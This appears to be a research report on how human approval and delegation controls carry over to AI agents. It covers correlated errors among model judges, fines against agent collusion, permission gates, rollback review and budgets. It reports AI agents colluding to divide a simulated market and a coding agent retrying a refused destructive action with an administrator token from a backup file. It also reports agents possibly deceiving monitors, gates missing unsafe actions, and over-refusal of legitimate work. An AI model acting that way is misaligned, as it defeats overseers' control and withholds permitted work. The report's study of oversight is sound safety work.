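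Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the crisis that occurs. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to the actual attacker and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Arceneaux argues that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes the crisis more dangerous.

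The president faces the greatest time pressure and may have only minutes to decide during a missile attack. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, notes that the United States built its forces to be able to respond before an attack destroys most of them. He proposes an option to delay the response, which would give the president more time to find out whether a warning is real. The country would have to pay for weapons and communications that can survive the attack.

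Strict procedures also fail when people stop following them. In August 2007, an Air Force crew at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people were required to check whether the missiles carried warheads, but they had all fallen into the same careless routine and none checked properly. No one noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

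### Human approval of AI-assisted force

AI is speeding up the work that comes before a decision to attack. Matei and Reed (2025) report in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that the US Army used to take 12 hours to process satellite images for strike recommendations and now takes less than a minute. If a commander then thinks for ten minutes, that used to be about 1% of the total time and is now more than 90%, so commanders will feel more pressure to hurry or skip this step. They also warn of automation bias and of senior officers using better information to micromanage.

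US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in the version issued in January 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The strictest approval applies to a type of weapon, months or years before it fires. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including those that defend bases or ships against sudden attack while an operator supervises and can intervene.

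Political leaders have gone further than the directive in their public statements. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". These statements don't specify whether a person must approve each strike or only set the limits within which a weapon operates.

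On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

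### What delegation needed

Delegation worked best when the people given authority had the information to use it and someone above them could notice a mistake. Both conditions were missing on 3 October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's inquiry found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and that an equipment failure then cut off much of their communication. A minute before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there realised they were the hospital's. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, telephoned during the attack, but the headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the error, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

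The headquarters at Kunduz could have caught the mistake without making any judgement about the battle. An automated check could have compared the coordinates with the list. Software agents can also be given limits of this kind in advance.

Subordinates also needed to understand the wider plan. On 6 August 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, Prussian commanders attacked a strong French position at Spicheren on their own initiative, while Moltke was still preparing a larger movement to trap the French. The Prussians won, but they lost more men than the French, who escaped. Prussian training encouraged such initiative, but the commanders had acted without enough regard for what the rest of the army was trying to do.

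Superiors also had to support people who used their authority in good faith. According to Army doctrine, subordinates take more initiative when they believe their commander will accept the outcome. An officer who expects to be punished for any mistake will ask for permission even when it isn't required, much as FBI employees avoided searches that the rules allowed.

Meeting these conditions took a great deal of work before any urgent decision arose. McChrystal's force held a daily briefing for thousands of people, and missile crews rehearse for an order that none has ever received. Counting only the minutes between a request and its approval leaves out this work and makes delegation look easier than it was.

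## Whether evidence from human institutions applies to AI agents

Many delays in intelligence agencies and armies had human causes. A deputy director needed weeks to read requests, and officials held back information for fear of damaging their careers. AI agents read quickly and have no careers to protect. But other delays arose because each person had only part of the information, which is often true of agents too.

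### The case for transfer

Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that research on how organisations cope with bounded rationality, the limits on people's attention, memory and time when they make decisions, should also apply to AI agents. Organisations split large problems into small ones and give each person the information needed for one of them. Agents have comparable limits, since a language model can take in only so much text at once and an agent in a team usually sees only its own part of the task.

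Some of that research is arithmetic, which applies equally to people and software. The economist Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence and has to start again after any interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of those. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker needs an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch and the second about 1,200. An agent that might crash during a long task benefits in the same way from saving its work at each stage, and an approval gate is a natural place to save it. The formulas for waiting lines and for combining reviewers' errors also apply to both people and software.

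Waites argues that software can enforce some controls better than any human organisation. A company can ask a human reviewer not to open certain files, but an agent without access can't open them. Waites built a writing system on this principle. One agent drafts a document, another checks it against the sources, and another judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the source-checking agent classed 52% of drafts as fabricated. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between first submission and acceptance, though the system completed only 69% of its tasks. The study didn't test a version without this separation between agents, so it doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

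*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that agents acting in a physical or simulated space performed better in hierarchies based on organisation theory. A human expert designed better-balanced hierarchies than a language model did. The model's designs tended to be too complicated unless another agent criticised them.

### What happens when a manager agent can demand revisions

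Theories about how people respond to authority may not hold for agents. One theory predicts that a manager who can insist on changes will push a team towards a clearer position. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this with teams of five agents that wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Two teams with the same models, roles and data reported on each laptop. In one team the manager agent could only comment, and in the other it could also send work back at most twice.

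The power to send work back increased token use by 51.5% and made the reports slightly worse. They scored an average of 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.72 without it, and were also less clear. They contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Before any revision, the drafts were worded much like those of the team without this power, so the revisions probably made the reports worse. The differences in quality are small, and language models did the scoring.

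Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only give opinions. Their experiment supports the claim about harm more strongly than the claim about benefit, because both teams already reported the checkable specifications accurately.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that giving agents fixed roles copies a human limitation, because a person needs retraining to move from design to analysis, while an agent can switch at once. But in its tests, agents with almost complete freedom scored lowest (0.50), and agents that worked in sequence with limited freedom scored highest (0.72).

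### How agents differ from employees

Overseeing agents takes less work than overseeing people, partly because software can record every action in milliseconds, whereas FBI staff had to write out their reasons for each search. Somebody still has to read the records, though, and even a complete log may not show why a model acted as it did.

A company can also copy an AI reviewer in seconds, while a human approver takes weeks or months to hire and train. If the company lets AI reviewers make the decisions, it can add more of them whenever requests are waiting.

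Model reviewers also don't need rest. The people in Anthropic's test caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but a model can start afresh with each request. However, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that agents have trouble keeping to their assigned roles over many turns. They also expect monitoring to cost more as a system grows, especially if its agents can take many kinds of action. They conclude that a group of agents can't simply adopt the structure of the human organisation it imitates.

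The faster a mistake is repeated, the more there is to fix by the time someone notices. Suppose a clerk misunderstands a rule and sends a wrong payment every five minutes until a supervisor notices an hour later. If each payment takes 20 minutes to recover, recovering all 12 takes four hours. An agent that sends one every ten seconds makes 360 wrong payments in the same hour, and recovering them takes 120 hours. A company that relies on after-the-fact audits therefore has to audit agents much sooner than employees, or limit how much the agents can do before someone checks.

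### How often models make the same mistakes

Copying a reviewer shortens the line but doesn't provide a second opinion, since copies of one model make nearly identical errors. Using different models helps less than one might expect. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. However many reviewers a company adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

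Hossain and colleagues found that their ten model judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They also tested some of the strongest models available in 2026. The judges had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
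| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small models made the group's errors more independent, but the three strong models were still more accurate without them, which suggests that independence helps little if the extra reviewers are often wrong.

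Shared errors also weaken gates. When Yang paired two Claude models, both missed the same forbidden actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar overlap among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely more than the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

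Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison with models probably favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most human annotators gave. These results suggest that models share more errors than people do, though people share them too, as American intelligence agencies did over Iraq's weapons.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compared 130 models, also found that better models tend to share more errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models' confidence may not reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared,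 though the sample was very small.

A company can look for reviewers that differ more from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers in pairs, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. The models whose writing differed most had about half as much correlated failure on separate tests as those whose writing differed least. The relationship is modest, so comparing their writing can help a company choose candidates but can't replace testing them together.

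### Rules and penalties in a simulated market

An employee who breaks a rule may lose a promotion or a job. An agent has neither, so a company has to give it some other reason to comply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fines could provide one.

Two agents ran competing firms that each sold the same two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

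Firms in such a market can earn more if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus the number of units sold, and each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with a different product cheaper for each firm. If they compete in both products, each earns about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, both earn $900 and customers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63. The firms can settle into this arrangement without agreeing to it.

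The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions. The second added text to the agents' prompts that banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. The third had a published system of penalties. Software compared each round's figures with fixed thresholds and could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Both agents received a notice of their status every round.

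| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written ban had little overall effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

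Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from dividing the market for a round, p is the chance that doing so triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss from that penalty. In the example above, Δπ is $178. A 35% fine on a profit of $900 costs $315, so it deters the firm if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. Under the written ban S was zero, so no amount of monitoring could make dividing the market unprofitable. The agents had an instruction to pursue profit and another that made compliance costly, with nothing to make up the difference.

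The fines may not account for all of the improvement, though. The notices also included practical advice to diversify across products, which the written ban lacked. Testing the notices without fines would have separated the two effects. The software also penalised nearly the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Two agents that learned to avoid those patterns while both producing less of everything would have looked competitive.

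The main results cover market structure and profit, not time or computation, so they don't show whether enforcement slowed the agents. The monitoring software used no language model and probably added little delay, but it acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Total profit fell by 16%. Lower profit was partly intended, since customers gain from competition, but the figure also includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the system small because every added rule increases overhead and creates another possible loophole.

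### Which controls on collusion carry over

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks at a wider range of human controls. Its analysis is conceptual and doesn't test the full set.

| Human control | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower rewards, fewer tools or exclusion | A developer can relaunch a penalised agent as a new one |
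| Leniency for informers | Immunity for the first agent to report collusion | Agents may file false reports, or collude without recognising it |
| Monitoring and audit | Logs of messages and actions, with random audits | Similar models may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed information, changing partners | The same limits obstruct legitimate cooperation |
| Governance | Separate operators from overseers, rotate both, let people shut the system down | People can't follow millions of interactions a day |

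Idowu and colleagues think monitoring and audit carry over most naturally to AI agents, because agents already produce detailed records. Penalties depend on each agent having a stable identity. The retailer controls all ten of its agents and can keep a penalty in force after an update, but it can't stop an outside developer from relaunching a banned agent under another name.

A company that uses AI to monitor its agents also needs a way to check the monitor. Agents might learn to deceive the monitor or collude with it, and a second AI monitor could have the same weakness. Idowu and colleagues call this problem "the governance of the governance layer" and offer no complete solution.

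People could check a random sample of the monitor's decisions. If the monitor made a million decisions a day, checking 1,000 of them at 50 seconds each would take about 14 hours, or a day's work for two people. This would reveal a common fault quickly. But if the monitor missed ten serious frauds a day, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

### Judging each kind of lesson

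The lessons from human institutions that transfer best to AI agents concern how many requests an approver can handle and who has access to information. Requests queue up behind a single human approver whether they come from soldiers or AI agents. Dividing information limits what one compromised agent can reveal, and software enforces the division more reliably than a rule that people have to remember. Unclear prohibitions also seem to make both people and AI models too cautious. FBI agents refused to share information that the rules let them share, and older models refused harmless requests after a general safety warning, even though they faced no career risk.

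Lessons from human institutions apply poorly to AI agents when they assume independent judgement. Requiring two missile crews out of five to act makes an unauthorised launch very unlikely because the crews are unlikely to fail together. Five copies of one model would often fail together, so the same rule would give much less protection. Delays caused by human reading time or fatigue also poorly predict how long a model reviewer will take, though they still apply wherever a person has the final say.

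Penalties have worked in a simulated market where agents pursued profit and a fine reduced it. They have not been tested on a refund agent, which has no profit to lose. The central claim of mission command, that subordinates who understand a superior's purpose can safely choose their own methods, has not been tested either. Fei and colleagues' models of historical governments can't answer these questions because they change many features at once. A better test would change only one feature, as Agachan and colleagues did. For example, it could give two otherwise identical teams the same limits and tell only one of them the purpose of the task.

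## Design choices that reduce the cost of constraints

A company can keep the same rules for its agents and pay much less to apply them, depending on which actions it checks, when it checks them and who does the checking. It first needs to know when approval before an action is worth the price. The formula that compared the time a check takes with the time it saves also works in money. Approval pays if

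q·d·L > w + (1 − q)·f·V

As before, q is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions caught, and f is the share of good actions refused. L is the loss avoided by catching a harmful action, w is the loss from the review and the wait, and V is the value of a good action.

Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful, and that the approver catches 80% of them but also refuses 5% of good actions. Each review costs $2, including the wait, and a good action is worth $10. If a harmful refund loses $50, approval saves an average of $0.40 per refund and costs about $2.50. If a harmful supplier payment loses $20,000, approval saves an average of $160 per payment for the same cost. With these invented figures, approval saves more than it costs when a harmful action would lose more than about $312.

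Requiring approval for refunds would lose money even if the check were free and instant, because false denials alone cost about 50 cents per refund, more than the 40 cents that approval saves. Besides making review cheaper, the company would have to refuse fewer good refunds or make each refusal less harmful, for instance by correcting the amount instead of refusing. For the supplier payment, $10 is probably too low a value for V, since an unpaid supplier may stop delivering, but approval would still be worthwhile unless each false denial cost more than about $3,200.

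Each of the following choices changes one or more terms of the formula.

| Choice | Main effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sort actions by risk | Fewer actions incur w | Measured, with very different results |
| Approve a plan, budget and limits once | Spreads w over many actions and caps L | Budgets measured, human approval of them not |
| Act first and audit later | Removes most of the wait | Undoing measured, sampling mostly calculated |
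| Run reviews in parallel | Shortens the wait | Calculated |
| Limit rejections and waiting | Caps w for any one task | In use, but with little evidence on the best limits |
| Vary the strength of checking | Matches w to L | Proposed |

### Sorting actions by risk

If only a quarter of the retailer's 60 hourly requests need approval, 15 an hour reach an approver who can decide 72. The average time to a decision is then 1/(72 − 15) of an hour, or about 63 seconds, compared with 5 minutes when every request needs approval. This saves less time if the risky requests are also the difficult ones. If each took 2 minutes to decide, the approver could handle only 30 an hour and the average would be 4 minutes.

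*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and leaves everything else, including actions nobody anticipated, for a person to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent announces an action and the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it.

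Commercial products already use tiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Small actions sometimes belong in the highest tier. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, lets its agent edit files in the user's project without asking. Edits elsewhere in the user's home directory always need approval because they could change the agent's own permissions.

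Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions so that only some need review. According to Anthropic, tools that only read files run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a model reviewer, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about the actions that the first one flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of Claude's unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, because it released some that the first stage had caught.

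### How sorting by risk fails

Even a good reviewer can't catch a dangerous action if the software puts it in a low tier that skips review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with requests that often left it unclear what the agent was allowed to change. According to the besthub.dev article *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits, which skipped the reviewer, so every unsafe edit went ahead. Agents could often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. Overall, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%).

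Those rates are much worse than Anthropic's, partly because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer since their April 2026 test. Even so, the result shows that a company needs to test its sorting rules separately from its reviewer.

Sorting can also fail when every action is in the right tier. Suppose the retailer doesn't require approval for refunds under $100, and a fraudster uses several accounts to claim sixty refunds of $90. The company loses $5,400 without the approver ever seeing a request. The refunds are worth reviewing only as a series. Software can catch this by adding up refunds per bank account and per day, though a patient fraudster could spread the claims over more accounts.

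A total can't catch a sequence of different steps, such as reading a supplier's bank details and then sending an email. Tallam therefore argues that the control system must keep a record of what happened earlier in the session. An agent that has read confidential material might lose its usual permission to send anything outside the company. Tallam tested the speed and correctness of the core software but has not tried the full design on working agents. The design would also block some legitimate work, since an agent may need to read a confidential invoice before answering the supplier who sent it.

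### Approving a plan, a budget and limits once

An approver can agree to a plan and set limits on how the agents carry it out, instead of deciding on every action. Mission command works on a similar principle. Reviewing the retailer's 100 daily supplier payments at 50 seconds each takes 83 minutes, while a ten-minute review of one plan covering them all averages six seconds per payment. People may also read plans more carefully, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests.

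*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) presents the most detailed design of this kind. A contract has seven parts, shown here with an invented example for the retailer's payment agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Invoices that match a purchase order |
| Output | A payment and a ledger reference for each |
| Skills | Reading invoices, paying listed suppliers |
| Resources | 100 payments, $50,000 and 200,000 tokens |
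| Time | Eight hours |
| Success | Every invoice paid once or returned with a reason |
| Termination | Any limit reached, or the approver cancels |

An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget. If agent j receives a budget bⱼ and the agent above it has B, then

Σbⱼ ≤ B

If the orchestrator has $50,000 and gives one agent $30,000, the other agents can have at most $20,000 between them, however many there are. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and returning unused amounts to a common pool. Even if the plan is wrong, the company can't lose more than $50,000 in payments before someone reviews it.

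In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. They gave the pair 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with limits and 60.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the limits did lower the success rate, the pair used about a ninth as many tokens per solved problem with them.

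The average of 3,461 tokens is far below the limit of 50,000, so the token limit can rarely have stopped the agents. Most of the saving probably came from allowing fewer rounds and from telling the agents how much budget they had left. Token use varied enormously when there were no limits, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the difference. A company whose agents rarely get stuck would save less.

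The token count for a model call is often available only after the call ends, so a token budget can stop the next call but not the current one. In a second experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the software halted it. Spending limits can be exact, because the payment agent has to state the amount before it pays. Limits can also be too tight. On logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%.

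Ye and Tan leave for future work the question of when a contract should require human approval. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) tests a related idea in a simulated review process. There, an agent could let work proceed despite a known problem only if published policy allowed that exception and a current mandate covered that stage. The problem and the action needed to fix it stayed on the record.

People are poor at foreseeing what they will want to forbid, which weakens advance permission even when it comes with a budget. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules blocked far fewer excess actions than people who decided on each action individually. A plan can also go out of date. If a thief takes over a supplier's email account at noon, a plan approved that morning still allows payments to that supplier.

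### Acting first and auditing later

When someone can undo an action, L is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime. Correcting a ledger entry may take two minutes, so making agents wait for approval of every entry would almost certainly lose money. This approach is limited when some of the harm is permanent, as with emergency surveillance orders, where a judge can stop the surveillance later but can't restore the privacy already lost.

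Who decides whether to undo an action, and when, matters a great deal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. A model reviewer then reads a short report of what the command did. If the reviewer approves, the changes become permanent. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

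Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Arrangement | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 71.6% | 17.6% | None |
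| The agent sees the changes and can undo them | 35.3% | 22.5% | None |
| A reviewer reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer also sees the command's effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Leaving the decision to the agent worked poorly. It undid changes in only 66 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. That version ran in different agent software, so the comparison isn't exact. The reviewer that saw only text refused most of the safe twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous tasks. Showing it the effects nearly eliminated false denials without slowing it down. The median review took 3.2 seconds, compared with 3.3 for text alone. The isolated copy added about half a second per approved command and 1.5 seconds per refused one.

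The gain was less clear on 682 more varied programming tasks. Harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% without review to 6.7% with Caper, but the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because agents more often stopped or asked the user. When agents could see and undo their changes, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues explain that undoing changes can't recall a password an agent has already sent.

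Caper therefore blocks network access during the trial run, and it can't preview a payment at all. The retailer could get a similar benefit by holding the day's refunds and sending them together at 6 p.m. The agents could finish their work without waiting, and a reviewer could cancel any refund before then, though customers would get their money a few hours later.

When there are too many actions to audit them all, the company can check a random sample. Checking 40 of the day's 400 refunds at 50 seconds each takes 33 minutes, while checking all of them takes more than five and a half hours. If a misread rule causes 20 wrong refunds a day, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If there is only one fraudulent refund a day, the chance is 10%, and the company should expect to wait about ten days to see one.

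The sample should include actions that the software classified as safe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases once a system is in use. If the retailer's approver saw only flagged refunds, the company would never find out which problem refunds its sorting rules had missed.

### Running reviews in parallel

If a supplier payment needs three reviews by different people, each averaging 50 seconds, the reviews take an average of 150 seconds in sequence. If all three people start at once, the delay is only as long as the slowest review, which averages 92 seconds when review times vary as widely as in the waiting-line example. The reviewers still spend an average of 150 seconds between them, so working in parallel shortens the delay without reducing the attention required. It can even require more attention, because in sequence the other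 two wouldn't need to review a payment that the first reviewer had refused.

Running reviews in parallel doesn't make them more accurate. If three reviewers must all approve an action, they refuse the same good actions as they would reviewing in sequence.

When reviews finish in an unpredictable order, the system needs a rule for combining them that doesn't depend on which comes first. In *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), any refusal blocks the action. If nothing refuses it but some rule calls for human review, the action goes to a person. Otherwise it proceeds, provided that the required documents are in order. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the priority of refusals, the software wrongly allowed 21% of their 60,000 artificial test cases, compared with none before.

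Agents can also do other work while they wait. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores an action that needs approval and tells the agent the estimated wait. The agent can then serve another customer, and the stored action resumes with the same details once a person approves it. But the facts may have changed by then. If a customer's bank returns the money while a refund awaits approval, the refund would pay the customer twice, so the software should check the order again before sending it.

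### Limiting rejections and setting deadlines

An agent may keep retrying after a gate refuses an action, and the loop continues until something stops it. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent retries hardest when its control system doesn't recognise an action, whereas a person would read the error message and stop. In a test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a coding agent attempted one destructive operation seven times, trying every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused each time. Such attempts were uncommon, and the gate refused something in only five of 90 steps.

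Ending a loop by automatically approving work after three rejections is dangerous because rejected requests are much more likely to be harmful than average. If 1% of all actions are harmful, and a gate refuses 80% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones, then 14% of the requests it has refused once are harmful. If the gate's errors are independent, 98% of the requests it has refused three times are harmful. If it always gives the same answer to the same request, the figure stays at 14%. Forced approval would let all of these through, and anyone who knew the rule could get any action approved by asking often enough.

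Unlimited retries are risky even without forced approval. If the gate has an independent 80% chance of catching a harmful action at each attempt, the action has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. Limiting rejections protects the company as well as saving work, provided that the task then stops or goes to a person. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, and ends the process if there is no user to ask.

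Escalation needs a time limit too, because the person may not answer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request that times out is either cancelled or put on hold, never approved by default. Holding it keeps the work done so far. At the retailer, a request could go to a second approver after 15 minutes and then wait until somebody decides. Cancelling it instead would turn slow decisions into false denials, which would be common whenever requests arrived almost as fast as the approver could decide them.

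The company also has to make sure escalation works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming the person who owns each decision and testing the route by sending a real rejection through it. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in another reviewer, so that nobody has to approve requests faster than they can read them.

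### Varying the strength of the check

The best check for a refund may be the wrong one for a large payment. If the error rates Anthropic reports for its two-stage reviewer held at the retailer, using the quick stage alone would save 47 cents per refund but cost 84 cents in false denials, while using both stages would save 42 cents and cost 4 cents. For a payment with $20,000 at risk, the quick stage alone would be better by about $20 per payment, because catching more harmful payments matters far more than refusing a few good ones.

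In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose Arbiter-K, a system that would make this choice for each action. It gives each session a "reliability budget", which limits the computation spent on checking and the risk that remains afterwards. It then selects one of five levels based on how critical the action is and how much of the budget is left.

| Level | Check | Typical delay |
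|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Fixed rules | Microseconds |
| 2 | A small model | Low |
| 3 | A leading model | High |
| 4 | A person | Minutes or hours |

Wen and colleagues do not report testing the budget. A flood of trivial requests could use it up before a harmful one arrives. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire human reviewers, and the same method could exhaust a checking budget. Stopping the agents when the budget runs out would be safer than continuing with weaker checks.

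Researchers have tested the rules that Arbiter-K enforces. Arbiter-K labels data from private files or untrusted sources, and the label carries over to anything the agent derives from that data. Labelled data can't be used in a high-risk action, such as sending a message outside the company, until it passes a check. These rules address some of the harmful sequences of actions that reviewing one action at a time would miss.

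In a replay of 1,914 recorded dangerous steps, the rules built into OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, blocked 6.2%. Adding Arbiter-K raised this to 93.0% but wrongly blocked 13 more of the 312 harmless steps tested, lowering the share that passed from 93.0% to 88.8%. One group of Arbiter-K's rules blocked 93.0% of the dangerous steps on its own. Combining that group with OpenClaw's rules blocked more harmless steps but no more dangerous ones, so an extra check can cause false denials without adding protection. Because the steps were recorded, the test doesn't show whether a live agent would have found another way to do harm or to finish its work.

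### How much caution costs

Strict settings can stop a lot of ordinary work. In *Parallax* (2026), the default configuration of a control system blocked none of 50 legitimate development actions, while the strictest blocked 18.

VeriWeave Govern shows the same problem in a system that sends doubtful cases to people. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, covering public administration, company computer systems and data use. Two people independently decided whether the agent's action in each scenario should go ahead, go to human review or be refused, and they agreed on all 150.

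| Decision | Human annotators | VeriWeave Govern |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80 | 50 |
| Send to review | 20 | 50 |
| Refuse | 50 | 50 |

The software's decisions differed from the annotators' in 30 cases, and in each one it sent an action for review that they would have allowed. It never allowed an action that they would have stopped, but it sent reviewers two and a half times as many cases as the annotators thought necessary. At 50 seconds each, the extra 30 reviews would take 25 minutes, and every agent involved would have to wait.

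The strictness seems to have come from the written policy, not from the software. Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, applied equivalent rules and also sent to review 30 cases that the annotators would have allowed. The developers had marked 30 of the 80 cases the annotators allowed as needing review, before the annotators saw the scenarios. A company with the same problem could reduce the number of reviews by making its rules more specific, without weakening enforcement.

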